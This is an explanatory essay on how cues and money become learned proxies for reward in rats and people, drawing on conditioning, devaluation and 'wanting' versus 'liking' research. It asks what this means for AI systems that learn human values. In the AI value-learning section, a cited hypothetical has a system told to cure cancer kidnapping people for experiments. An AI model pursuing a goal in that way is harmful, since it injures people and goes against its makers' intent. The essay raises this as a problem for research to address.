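# Learned proxies for reward in humans and what they imply for inferring human values

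## Reward, learned value and the task of inferring what people value

People come to want things that at first only led to something else they wanted. Money is the usual example, but praise, a familiar brand and the buzz of a phone can work the same way. A *learned proxy* for reward is a cue, object or action that has gained motivational force because it predicted or produced reward. The term leaves open whether wanting the proxy is a mistake. Psychologists and neuroscientists explain how proxies form largely with reinforcement learning, a body of theory shared with computer science about how an agent can learn from rewards and punishments which actions to take. Some AI safety researchers have proposed AI systems that find out what people value and then act on it. Such a system would learn from people whose wants already include learned proxies.

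Suppose a woman takes on extra shifts in her twenties to pay for rent and food. Forty years later she has more money than she will ever spend, but she still saves every month and turns down trips she would enjoy because they would reduce the balance. If someone asks what the money is for, she has no particular answer; she likes to see it grow. If an AI system manages her finances and has been told to serve her values, what should it record as the thing she values?

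### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning, *reward* is the signal or outcome that drives learning, and a *reward function* is the rule that fixes how rewarding each outcome is in itself. *Value* means something else: the total future reward an agent can expect from a situation or an action. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the theory for philosophers, separates the two with a cup of coffee. Drinking it is rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, yet grinding has high value, because it is a step on the way to the coffee. An agent's *value function* is its learned estimate of such values. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science writes the quantity that the agent estimates as the expectation of

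r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards the further off they lie.

A programmer who builds an artificial learner writes its reward function. Nobody does this for an animal or a person, and where biological rewards come from is a puzzle. Haas relays a version of it from the neuroscientists Juechems and Summerfield, in which the taste of an apple reaches the brain as one more sensory observation with no reward value attached, so the brain has to assign one. In people, reward refers primarily to outcomes that are innately rewarding, of which food and water are the uncontroversial examples. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, adds company and curiosity, on the evidence that very young children seek to bond with adults in every culture researchers have studied, and that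 they seek novelty even when it brings them nothing else.

In these terms, the woman's wages were at first like the ground coffee, with high value but no reward of their own. Rigoli describes the same distinction as one between means and ends, and asks how something that was only a means could become an end.

### How a cue picks up value

The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the most influential rule for this kind of learning in 1972. Niv and Schoenbaum (2008), in *Dialogues on prediction errors*, explain it as error correction, in which the learner makes a prediction, sees what happens, and moves the prediction part of the way towards the result.

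V(new) = V(old) + η × (R − V(old))

V is the estimated value of a cue, and R is the reward that follows it. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves V. The term in brackets, reward received minus reward expected, is the *prediction error*.

Suppose a tone precedes food worth 10, and the learning rate is 0.2. The tone starts with no value.

| Pairing of tone and food | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
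|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 4.88 |

Each error is smaller than the one before, so the value climbs more and more slowly towards 10 (ten pairings bring it to about 8.9). Once the tone predicts the food completely, learning stops. The rule also adds up the predictions of all the cues present. If a light comes on together with a tone that already predicts the food, the light gains no value because no error remains. On this account, a proxy forms only when the reward is at least partly unexpected.

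Rescorla and Wagner's rule updates once, at the end of a trial. Experience outside the laboratory doesn't divide into trials, and computer scientists, drawing partly on the conditioning data, developed a *temporal-difference* rule that updates whenever expectations change. Its prediction error is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

that is, the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the situation the agent has reached, minus the value of the situation it has left. Haas borrows an illustration from weather forecasting. A forecaster who on Monday gives a 90% chance of rain for Saturday, and on Tuesday only 60%, can correct Monday's forecast on Tuesday, without waiting to see whether it rains.

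Under the temporal-difference rule, one proxy can create another. If the tone has a value of 4.88 and a light comes on just before it, expectation jumps from 0 to 4.88 when the tone begins, even if no food follows. Ignoring discounting, this jump is a prediction error, and it raises the light's value to 0.2 × 4.88, or about 0.98, although the light has never been paired with food. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning, and Niv and Schoenbaum consider it the basis of money's motivating effects. For the saver, value would pass from food to cash, and then from cash to the figure on a bank statement.

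### When the food loses its worth

An experimenter can make the food worthless without sounding the tone, for instance by letting the animal eat the food and then giving it a drug that makes it ill. The tone's value is still 4.88, because the rule changes a value only when a prediction error follows the cue, and the animal hasn't heard the tone since. A *cached value* is a stored value like this one, which stays the same until new experience changes it, even if the outcome behind it has lost its worth. When the tone is paired with the worthless food, its value falls to 3.90, then 3.12, and takes eight pairings to drop below 1.

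An animal could also work out the tone's value each time from a model of the world, meaning a stored record of what leads to what and how good each outcome is. It would then store two separate facts, that the tone leads to food and that food is worth 10. Illness changes the food's value to 0, so the animal gets 0 the next time it works out the tone's value.

The cached number can't be updated from the news in the same way, because it is a single sum. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) explains that the learner never stored the parts of that sum separately, so it can't subtract the part that came from the food. The paper gives the everyday example of a road block. Someone with a mental map who hears that the road home is closed can replan immediately, but a cached preference for the usual turn changes only after the person has encountered the road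 block.

Choosing by cached values takes little computation, though, because the agent only has to pick the largest number. An agent that uses a model has to search a branching set of possible futures, which takes time and memory and adds error with every step. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain does both and relies on whichever estimate is more certain. Drummond and Niv compare this to expert chess, where players in the middle of a game go mostly by a learned sense of which positions are good, and calculate every line only near the end. So a cached value of 4.88 for a tone that no longer leads to anything good doesn't mean the animal's learning is broken, since the value was a fair summary of the past when the animal stored it.

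### The logic of outcome devaluation

The gap between 4.88 and 0 affects behaviour, and *outcome devaluation* tests for it. Most versions use an action instead of the tone in the example above. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unappealing, either by feeding the rat its fill of them or by making it ill after it eats them. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it delivers nothing. The pellets are withheld because, as Daw and colleagues stress, the rat could otherwise learn during the test that pressing now earns something bad, which would lower even a purely cached value.

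Once its pellets lose their value, a rat that decides whether to press based on their current value should press less than a rat whose pellets kept their value. A rat that acts on a cached value should carry on as before. Psychologists call pressing *goal-directed* if it drops and a *habit* if it persists. Rats show both patterns, depending partly on how much training they have had.

Persistence is evidence of caching only if the animal has had a chance to learn that the outcome has lost its value. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment by the psychologist Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press for food. Some of them were later full, and as long as no food came, they pressed just as much as the rats that were still hungry. They had only ever eaten that food while hungry, so as far as they knew it was still good. Once pressing produced food again, they tasted it on a full stomach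 and gave up after a few trials.

A second limit matters more for the saver. An action that survives devaluation no longer depends on the present worth of the devalued outcome, but there are two quite different ways for this to happen. The action may run off automatically, with no outcome in view at all. Or the thing that the action produces may have become worth having in itself. A woman who goes on saving when there is nothing she wants to buy could be in either condition, and a plain lever-press experiment doesn't separate them. (Experiments in which animals work for the cue alone come closer.)

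Real animals also do not always behave as the arithmetic predicts. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) discusses rats that learned to shrink away from a lever whose appearance signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water. Injections then gave the rats a salt hunger they had never experienced before. When the lever next appeared, they approached and nibbled it without having tasted the salt again, whereas a cached value would have stayed negative. *Reward Bases* cites a related result for dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain linked to prediction errors. The dopamine response to a lever was already weaker on the first trial after experimenters had devalued the food it signalled. The figure of 4.88 therefore describes what one learning process would store, and the animal may behave differently. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science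 also warns that habits and goal-directed actions may not correspond neatly to cached and model-based computation in the brain, although the two distinctions are commonly treated as the same.

### Machines that learn what people value

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, defined *value learners* as agents that can learn and then maximise a utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes) they did not start with, provided their designers specify what counts as evidence about it. Dewey worried that a powerful AI built only to collect reward would often pursue goals that conflict with people's.

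Soares (2015) explains in *The Value Learning Problem* why designers can't write human values in by hand. People care about many features of an outcome, and a system whose goal mentions only some of them may push the others to extremes. For example, a system told to cure cancer without harming the patient might kidnap people to experiment on. The system must also be built to pursue what its makers meant, because it could understand their intent without acting on it. Soares compares this to how people relate to natural selection. They know that sex is pleasurable because it led to reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

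Behaviour is one obvious source of evidence about what people value. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and arrives at behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem Ng and Russell address in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), starts from behaviour, assumes it is optimal, and seeks the reward function for which it is optimal. Economists similarly infer preferences from people's choices, as AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes, though usually from single choices rather than long sequences.

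Inferring what a person values from her behaviour always requires a model of how she chooses. Even under the simplest model, in which people choose optimally, more than one reward function usually fits the behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. The saver's monthly transfers are optimal if money is rewarding in itself, and equally optimal if she is building a reserve against some disaster she has never mentioned. They are even optimal if every outcome has zero reward, because then no action is better than any other. Ng and Russell propose preferring reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This leaves fewer candidates but still assumes optimal choice, and a person who acts on cached values may not choose optimally.

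The AI could record what the saver values in three ways. It could include money itself, because she now pursues it as an end, however she came to do so. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) points toward this answer by suggesting that human values are concepts which abstract over situations where people received rewards in the past, and which people now value "for their own sake". Or the AI could record whatever once made money worth having, such as food, safety and the pleasures it bought. Or it could decide case by case, counting some learned proxies as values and others as errors, in which case it needs a test to tell which kind her saving is.

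The AI's advice about one of those trips would depend on what it has recorded as her values. If it has recorded money itself, it has a reason to protect her balance. If it has recorded safety and pleasure, and she is already safe, it should tell her to go. An AI that sorts would have to find out more about her saving before advising her.

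## How cues paired with reward become worth working for

A *conditioned reinforcer* is a once neutral stimulus that, after repeated pairing with reward, will itself support the learning of a new action. When a rat presses a lever for food, we can't tell whether anything besides food has become worth having. The same question arises with the saver, who keeps adding to a number on a bank statement. To test this in animals, experimenters take the food away and let the animal work for the cue alone.

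### The new-action test

The procedure has two stages. In the first, a light comes on and food follows, whatever the rat is doing, until the rat heads for the food cup as soon as it sees the light. The experimenter then removes the food, and usually the cup, and gives the rat two levers. One turns on the light for a second or two when pressed, while the other does nothing or produces a cue that was never paired with food. If the rat comes to press the first lever more than the second, the light is a conditioned reinforcer.

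The action has to be new because a cue can control behaviour without the animal seeking it. A rat that salivates at the light, or approaches and gnaws it (*sign-tracking*), may only be directing its reactions to food at the light. A rat may also keep pressing a lever that used to earn food because pressing has a cached value of its own. A new action has never earned anything except the cue, so if the rat learns it, the cue is reinforcing the action. The second lever controls for restlessness and curiosity, which should raise pressing on both levers.

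Gerdjikov, Baker and Beninger (2010), in *Amphetamine-induced enhancement of responding for conditioned reward in rats*, used darkness as the cue. In each of four daily sessions, the lights in the box went out 80 times for three seconds. Food followed every time in the first session and a random third of the time after that. On each of four test days, 36 rats pressed a lever that switched off the lights more often than a lever that did nothing, although neither produced food. Two other groups of 12, one trained with only the darkness and the other with only the food, did not reliably prefer the lever that switched off the lights. This suggests that the first group's preference wasn't simply a liking for the dark. The rats had already learned to press a lever for food in a different box, which could explain some of their pressing but not their preference for one lever.

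### Making the food worthless

A rat might press for the light only because it expects food to follow, much as a driver follows road signs for the sake of the town. A simple sum separates the two possibilities:

worth of pressing = r(cue) + p × r(food)

Here r(cue) is what the cue itself is worth to the rat, r(food) is what the food is worth, and p is how likely the rat thinks food is to follow the cue. If the rat treats the cue purely as a means, r(cue) is 0. If an experimenter then makes the food worthless before putting in the levers, the second term is also 0, however high p is, and this rat has no reason to learn the new action. A rat for which r(cue) is above 0 should still learn it.

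Parkinson and colleagues (2005) ran this test in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus*. As Rigoli describes the design, rats first saw a visual cue followed by sugar dissolved in water. They then received the sugar together with lithium chloride, a chemical that makes them sick. In the last stage, pressing a lever produced only the visual cue, and the rats still pressed it.

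Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, repeated the test with 11 rats and flavoured sugar pellets. Over two to three weeks, the rats learned that a 30-second cue led to three pellets. Some of the rats were then given the pellets for ten minutes in their home cage and injected with lithium chloride immediately afterwards. After two or three rounds, they stopped eating the pellets. The other rats got the same injections, but on different days from the pellets. In the test, each rat could press a lever or pull a chain. One action produced one second of the food cue for every two responses on average, and the other produced a control cue. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats worked more for the food cue than for the control cue (p = 0.043), and devaluing the pellets made no detectable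 difference (p > 0.62).

Failing to find an effect in 11 rats is weak evidence that there is none. Burke and colleagues got the same result in the undamaged rats from a later experiment on brain lesions, as did Gerdjikov and colleagues in 27 rats, though the latter result was closer to statistical significance (p = 0.11). These studies are good evidence that a cue keeps some of its power after the food paired with it has lost its value, but they don't show that it keeps all of that power.

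Another experiment by Burke and colleagues suggests why a cue might lose part of its power. It relied on the effect described earlier, in which a new cue gains no value if it accompanies one that already predicts the food. Suppose a light already predicts a banana pellet, and the light and a new tone together now lead to a grape pellet, which the rat likes just as much. Since the outcome is no better than expected, the tone should gain no general value. But the flavour is a surprise, so the rat can still learn that the tone predicts grape. Five rats trained this way worked for the tone about as much as for an ordinary food cue. In a companion study, making the pellets worthless eliminated pressing for such a tone.

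So a rat may work for a cue because it brings a particular food to mind, in which case it stops once that food is spoiled. Or it may work for the cue regardless of the food. Rats probably work for an ordinary cue for both reasons, which seem to depend on different parts of the brain. Rigoli, citing a 2008 study by the same group, reports that rats need the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, to seek a cue as a means to a particular food, but not to seek it as an end. Damage centred on the basolateral amygdala, deeper in the brain, left rats with no preference for the food cue.

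### A cue two steps from the food

Rigoli describes a 1980 experiment by Rescorla on second-order conditioning, in which a cue gains value from another cue instead of from food. Animals learned that a visual cue led to food, and then that a tone led to the visual cue. After the experimenter devalued the food, the animals stopped reacting to the visual cue but still reacted to the tone, which was one step further from the food. Caching would explain this if the tone gained its value while the visual cue still had value.

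The loss of reaction to the visual cue seems to conflict with Parkinson and colleagues' result, in which the cue right next to the food still reinforced pressing. But Parkinson and colleagues counted presses that produced the cue, whereas Rescorla recorded the animals' reactions when the cue appeared. Rigoli reconciles the results by proposing that the nearer cue is partly a means and partly an end, while the remoter cue is only an end. The claim about the remoter cue is an extrapolation, because no one has yet tested whether animals will learn a new action for it after devaluation.

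Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, showed that rats will work for a cue linked to food only through another cue while the food is still good, but that this depends on the order of learning. Fifteen rats first heard sound B paired with sugar pellets, then heard sound A before B. These rats pressed a lever for A about as much as for B. Another 22 rats had the same pairings in reverse order, first hearing A before B and then B with pellets. They pressed for B but not for A.

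The second group had still learned to connect A with food, because in a later test they went to the food port when A sounded. *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex* found that rats' responses to a cue like A depend on how much they currently value the food. The second group could therefore infer food from A, yet they wouldn't work to hear it. This evidence suggests that a cue becomes worth working for only if it came before something that was already valuable at the time, and that being a sign of food isn't enough. People aren't limited in this way. Someone who has only heard that a foreign coin will buy lunch will go to some trouble to get one, though perhaps only as a means to lunch.

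### How a means could become an end

Rigoli builds these findings into a general account of how agents acquire ends. Conditioning first gives a cue a cached value. When the agent later plans, that value enters the reward function as though it were the cue's own worth. In the sum above, r(cue) changes from 0 to something like 4.88, the value the tone had after three pairings. The agent can then plan to reach the cue as it would plan to reach food.

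This differs from a habit, since the rat in a new-action test gets the cue through an action it has never used before. If the saver's bank closed and she found another with a better rate, she would be doing something similar, and her saving would be hard to describe as automatic.

Rigoli considers it too strict to exclude cached values from the reward function because they are learned estimates of it. That rule would exclude from the start the possibility that anyone could ever learn a reward function. This seems right, but it leaves two ways to describe the same rat. Either its reward function now includes the light, or its reward function is unchanged and the rat is acting on an out-of-date estimate. The experiments don't show which description is correct, because the rat would press the lever either way.

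Rigoli suggests that animals evolved to treat cues paired with reward as ends in themselves because this saves computation, as choosing by cached values generally does. Programmers give artificial planners subgoals for a similar reason. But an agent drops a subgoal when the goal behind it no longer matters, whereas it may keep pursuing an acquired end.

The account also covers punishments, and cues that something will *not* happen. Rigoli sets out four cases, following an older scheme by the psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh.

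| What the cue signals | What the cue becomes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A reward is coming | Acquired reward | Rats press a lever to see a food cue |
| A punishment is coming | Acquired punishment | Rats avoid a lever that produces a shock cue |
| An expected punishment won't come | Acquired reward | Animals prefer options that produce a safety signal |
| An expected reward won't come | Acquired punishment | Pigeons prefer a food cue alone to the same cue plus a "no food" cue |

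The evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others. Food cues are the only ones for which experimenters have devalued the outcome and then let the animal work for the cue. In a related finding for shock, rats that had stopped reacting to a shock cue still feared a second cue that had come before it. Researchers have not yet established whether animals want a safety signal for itself, and the last row rests mainly on one recent study of pigeons. Still, the third row may fit the saver best. If she once worried about making the rent, a healthy balance will have meant for years that nothing bad was about to happen, and she could have come to value it more for that reason than for anything she bought.

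### Are the cues only signposts?

Some psychologists doubt that such cues are rewards at all. Timothy Shahan's *Conditioned reinforcement and response strength* (2010) explored the view that they are signposts, which guide an animal towards reward without being rewarding themselves. Part of the evidence is that an animal's responding generally withstands disruption better when the animal has earned more food. If cues were rewards too, earning more of them should have a similar effect, but it appeared not to in the experiments Shahan reviewed.

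The signpost view explains behavior well when the food is still available and good. It has more trouble explaining why rats press for a cue after the food has made them ill, because there is no point in following a sign to food that is no longer good. It also doesn't easily explain the second group of rats in the study by Sharpe and colleagues, which didn't work for A even though A was a sign of food. A may have been a weak sign, though, because A and B had sounded together only 12 times.

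The cue could still be working as a signpost for reward, despite the devaluation results. Burke and colleagues describe what survives devaluation as *general affect*, a good feeling or expectation that the cue evokes without any particular food in mind. The rat may therefore still take the light as a vague sign that good things are nearby. Spoiling a single food wouldn't rule this out, because other foods are as good as ever. To rule it out, an experimenter would have to devalue everything the cue might stand for.

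The saver says she likes to see the balance grow. She may want the balance itself or the feeling it gives her, or that feeling may be a leftover expectation of things that money used to bring. I have found no experiment that settles which of these is true, and it isn't obvious that one could.

### Tokens, money and praise

The classic animal model of money comes from chimpanzees. In 1936 John Wolfe reported that chimpanzees could learn to put poker chips into a vending machine that gave them grapes. They would then work for chips, even when they had to wait before spending them, and they preferred chips that bought grapes to brass ones that bought nothing. The next year John Cowles showed that the chips also passed the new-action test, because chimpanzees would learn new tasks with chips as the only immediate reward. But these chips could always be exchanged for food, so a chimpanzee that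 valued them only as a way to get food would have behaved the same way.

*Money as tool, money as drug* (Lea and Webley, 2006) distinguishes two explanations of why people want money. On the tool theory, people want money for what they can exchange it for. On the drug theory, money acts on motives that evolved for something else, as a drug does, without providing the benefits those motives evolved to secure. Lea and Webley concluded that the tool theory can't explain everything people do with money, so the drug theory is needed too. The motives they proposed were an instinct for trading and one for playing with objects. Unlike conditioned reinforcement, this explanation doesn't require a history of pairing money with food. If they are right, someone could love money as an end for reasons that the rat experiments didn't test.

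The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought that money was special because it is paired with so many different rewards. On his account, a cue paired with both food and water should be worth more than a cue paired with food alone. He called such cues *generalized reinforcers* and counted school grades and phrases like "This is very good" among them. Rigoli reports that experiments have given this idea modest support at best. In 2022, Rigoli proposed instead that a cue's value depends on the number of contexts in which it predicts reward, so money should be worth more to someone who has spent it in several towns' markets than to someone who has used only one. Only circumstantial evidence supports this proposal so far.

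Whether or not money's generality adds to its value, it makes it hard to test if people want money for its own sake. An experimenter can make a rat stop wanting its food pellets in a few days. To do the same for money, the experimenter would have to make everything a person could buy worthless to them, including things they might want later or give to someone else. Still wanting to be paid after a large meal therefore doesn't show that a person values money as an end.

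Another problem is that praise may not be a learned proxy. Skinner's example of praise was a sentence, which people have to learn to understand, but Rigoli treats social approval as an innate reward. If Rigoli is right, the words are a learned cue for approval, and approval is rewarding without any learning. Someone who works for praise might then be more like the rat that works for food than the rat that works for a light.

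The closest human counterpart to the new-action test in Rigoli's review is a 1976 experiment by Sol Arenson with children. Some children saw a visual cue followed by a reward after they did the right thing, and others only watched this happen to another child. Later, both groups were more likely than untrained children to do something that produced the cue, even with no reward. The experiment didn't devalue the reward, so the children may have produced the cue because they hoped the reward would follow. In a gambling task, adults avoided options whose payout appeared alongside a cue previously paired with punishment, but the cue may have mattered only as a warning of punishment.

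In a related effect, a cue for a food prompts people to take an action that already earns that food. *Cue elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation* (2016) reports that this effect disappears when the food is devalued by making it unpleasant. But the participants weren't working to produce the cue, so the result isn't direct evidence about whether people seek cues for their own sake.

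Rigoli's claim that the evidence convincingly shows that humans treat acquired incentives as ends seems too strong to me. The experiments that separate wanting the cue from wanting the food it predicts were all done on rats, as were the lesion studies and the comparison of learning orders. There is good reason to think that cues and tokens motivate people, and it would be odd if such a basic process had disappeared in human evolution, but no experiment has decisively shown that people want the cue apart from the reward.

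### Taking over what other people want

People also seem to pick up ends from each other. Rigoli argues that someone who sees another person pursue a thing may come to want it too, even without any pairing with reward, and calls this *imitative incentive learning*.

Most studies that look like support for this have another explanation. In a 2004 study, people who read about someone trying to earn money then tried harder to earn it themselves, but only if they had cared about money beforehand, so the story seems to have activated a goal they already had. In a 2015 study, people chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, first for themselves and then for a partner, with feedback on what the partner preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their choices had moved towards the partner's. But the feedback could have acted as approval, in which case the shift was ordinary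 conditioning.

Rigoli's best evidence is a 2008 study in which Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek gave children aged three to five a plastic disc for correct answers. At first, the discs did not improve the children's performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, but couldn't see what they were doing to get them. Afterwards, the discs did improve their performance. Since the discs had never led to anything else, Rigoli concludes that the children now wanted them for their own sake. I'm less sure that this rules out a desire for approval, because a small child who sees an adult give discs to other children could easily take a disc as a mark of favour.

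A disc is a concrete object, but many of the things people say they value are abstract. Rigoli suggests how someone might come to value them. Suppose that other people's approval has taught a man to enjoy religious services, wear traditional clothes and defer to his parents. His brain may at some point detect what these have in common, respect for tradition, and he may then pursue it in situations where nobody has ever rewarded him for it. Rigoli acknowledges that this step is speculative and untested. Conditioned reinforcement is a reasonably well-supported account of how a light becomes worth pressing a lever for, but its extension to values such as generosity or humility is still a hypothesis.

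### When the reward stops coming

A conditioned reinforcer loses its power if the cue keeps appearing without the reward, a process called *extinction*. The error-correction rule predicts this, just as it predicts that the tone's value will fall when worthless food follows it. Every new-action test is also an extinction procedure, since each press brings the cue without the food.

Even so, the pressing can last for days. On the fourth day without food, the rats in the darkness experiment still preferred the lever that switched off the lights. Their training may have helped. Gerdjikov and colleagues had let food follow the darkness only a third of the time, because earlier work had found that this makes a stronger conditioned reward than food every time. The simple rule wrongly predicts a weaker one, since under it a cue that leads to food a third of the time should settle at about a third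 of the value of a cue that always does.

Extinction doesn't always erase what the animal learned. When a rat has stopped reacting to a cue in one box, the reaction often comes back in a different box, or in the same box after some time. The evidence comes from reactions like salivation and fear. Rigoli considers it an open question whether animals will also start *working* for an extinguished cue again in a new place.

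If the saver's balance were a plain conditioned reinforcer, decades of watching it grow without spending any of it should have extinguished its value. It may have kept its value because money still buys her groceries, and she doesn't separate the money she spends from the money she keeps. Or the balance may be a safety signal, which is difficult to extinguish because each year without a crisis seems to confirm that it keeps her safe. Or it may still bring her other rewards, such as pride or her family's respect. Rigoli notes that people's ethical values form mostly in childhood and adolescence and then change little, and takes this as a hint that acquired ends last. But those values may also last because they are still rewarded, since the people around us continue to approve of most of the values they taught us.

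## Wanting a reward without liking it

Experiments on rats, and later on people, have shown that wanting and enjoyment depend on partly separate processes in the brain, although we usually want things because we enjoy them or expect to. An animal can work harder for a reward without enjoying it more, or enjoy a food that it makes no effort to get. So we can't tell how much someone enjoys a reward from how strongly a cue for it attracts her. The saver says she likes to see her balance grow, and most people would accept this as the reason she keeps saving, but her enjoyment may not explain why she does.

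### Measuring "wanting" and "liking"

*Incentive salience* is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on attention and approach. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, calls it "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from considered desire, which involves a goal and some idea of how to reach it. "Wanting" tends to come in short bursts when a cue appears, and may not match what the person has decided. An ex-smoker who has no wish to start again may still feel a strong urge when a friend takes out a lighter. Usually "wanting" and considered desire agree, and "wanting" adds urgency to something the person already meant to do.

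"Liking" is the pleasure reaction to a reward when an animal or person consumes it. Researchers measure it in rats by squirting a liquid into the rat's mouth through a tube and watching its face. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. The rat gets the liquid whatever it does, so its reaction doesn't depend on whether it would have made the effort to drink. The term is in quotation marks because a facial reaction doesn't prove that the rat feels anything. People can also rate how pleasant something is and how much more of it they want, though these ratings don't cleanly separate "wanting" from considered desire.

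*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* lists three tests of whether a cue has incentive salience. The animal should approach the cue, work for the cue alone (the new-action test), and try harder to get the reward because of the cue. Experimenters use *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer* for the third test. A rat learns that pressing a lever earns food and, separately, that a sound predicts food. The experimenter then plays the sound while the rat is pressing, to see whether it presses more.

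### Rats that like sugar but won't eat

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two of the brain's reward regions. They never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips normally at a sweet liquid. Most neuroscientists in the 1980s thought that dopamine produced pleasure, and Berridge had expected rats without it to stop enjoying sugar. The lip-licking wasn't a fixed reflex, because a drug that makes food tastier increased it, and the rats began to gape at the sweet taste after training that gave them an aversion to it.

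An inability to move properly is unlikely to explain how such animals behave. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) discusses mice that are genetically unable to make dopamine. They starve among palatable food unless they receive daily doses of L-DOPA, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine. Yet they climb their cage walls easily, and when someone helps them to eat, they prefer sugar to blander food.

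When Berridge and colleagues instead used an electrode to promote dopamine release in rats, the rats ate eagerly, but their "liking" again stayed the same. To increase "liking", researchers have to inject other chemicals, such as opioids, into a few small patches of brain, each about a cubic millimetre in a rat. This can double or triple lip-licking. The same injection just outside a patch often increases only "wanting".

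Rats can even come to "want" something painful. Normally, a rat that touches an electrified rod once or twice keeps away from it. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala whenever rats were near the rod. The rats kept going back to touch it, and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although nothing suggested that the shocks had become pleasant. The experiment clearly shows that intense "wanting" can occur without "liking", but because it relied on direct brain stimulation, it doesn't show how often ordinary learning has the same effect.

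The human evidence is less dramatic but consistent with this. Drugs that block dopamine receptors reduce people's reported desire for more food, cocaine or heroin, but not the pleasure they report from it. Berridge adds that L-DOPA, which raises dopamine levels, doesn't make ordinary people report more pleasure. But dopamine also seems to act as a teaching signal, so these drugs may affect what people learn as well as what they want.

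### Same prediction, different pull

Rats that gnaw at a food cue are called *sign-trackers*. They are useful here because other rats also learn that the cue predicts food but don't gnaw at it. In the standard procedure, a lever slides out of the wall for a few seconds, and then food drops into a dish whether or not the rat presses the lever. Sign-trackers go to the lever, even though the food arrives elsewhere, while *goal-trackers* go to the dish and wait. Some rats switch between the two.

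In 2011 the neuroscientist Shelly Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine in both groups, which had learned equally well that the lever meant food. *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns of Nucleus Accumbens Activity* reports that six days of training increased the sign-trackers' dopamine release at the lever and decreased it at the food. Goal-trackers showed no such shift. Blocking dopamine stopped rats from learning to sign-track, but not from learning to goal-track. A rat therefore seems able to know what a cue predicts without being attracted to it, and the attraction seems to depend on dopamine.

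Later work has made the contrast less sharp. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking and goal-tracking responses* reports that rats needed D1 dopamine receptors to learn either behaviour, but needed D2 receptors only to learn sign-tracking. So goal-tracking also depends on dopamine, but is less sensitive to changes in it.

The dopamine response in Flagel's sign-trackers may instead have been a prediction error, which moves from the food to the cue as an animal learns. Heck and colleagues object that both groups learned the prediction, so both should have shown the shift. The two readings could be reconciled if sign-trackers rely mostly on cached values and goal-trackers on a model of what leads to what. A prediction error could then make the lever attractive.

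If sign-trackers rely on cached values, they should keep approaching the lever after the food has lost its value. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that they do. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking vs. goal-tracking behaviour* notes that other researchers have contested this, so it isn't safe to assume that every sign-tracker keeps acting on an out-of-date value.

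Whichever explanation is right, two animals with the same history of rewards can end up with different learned proxies. Even if we knew everything that has happened to the saver, we couldn't tell how strongly her bank balance attracts her. Unreliable rewards also make cues more attractive. Rats approach a cue more when it leads to food half the time than when it always does, which fits the earlier finding that a cue becomes a stronger conditioned reward when food follows it only occasionally. Heck and colleagues suggest that uncertainty encourages animals to explore and gather information, and that gambling exploits this.

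### A repulsive cue that became attractive overnight

The salt experiment mentioned earlier, in which newly salt-hungry rats approached a lever they had learned to shrink from, is the best evidence that "wanting" can change without new learning. Mike Robinson (not the Robinson who co-wrote the addiction theory) and Kent Berridge published it in 2013. In Berridge's account, the water that followed the lever was three times as salty as the sea, and at first the rats gaped and shook their heads at it. Drugs then made them hungry for salt by quickly draining their bodies of sodium and mimicking the hormonal signals of natural salt hunger. The hunger was new to them because laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, yet they jumped on the lever as eagerly as if it had signaled sugar.

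A cached value would have stayed negative, so it can't explain this. Planning from memory doesn't obviously explain it either, since the rats remembered the salt only as disgusting. Balleine's well-fed rats, described earlier, kept pressing for food until they had tasted it on a full stomach, but the salt-hungry rats didn't need to taste salt in their new state before wanting it. Berridge concludes that a cue and a bodily state together produce "wanting" on the spot. He thinks the cue is essential, and points out that people who become short of sodium may just feel slightly ill until they come across salt and want handfuls of it.

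The rats may still have been planning. They knew that the lever led to salt, and their bodies might have updated the value of salt directly, without any memory of it being good. The experiment rules out a fixed cached value more convincingly than it rules out this kind of planning.

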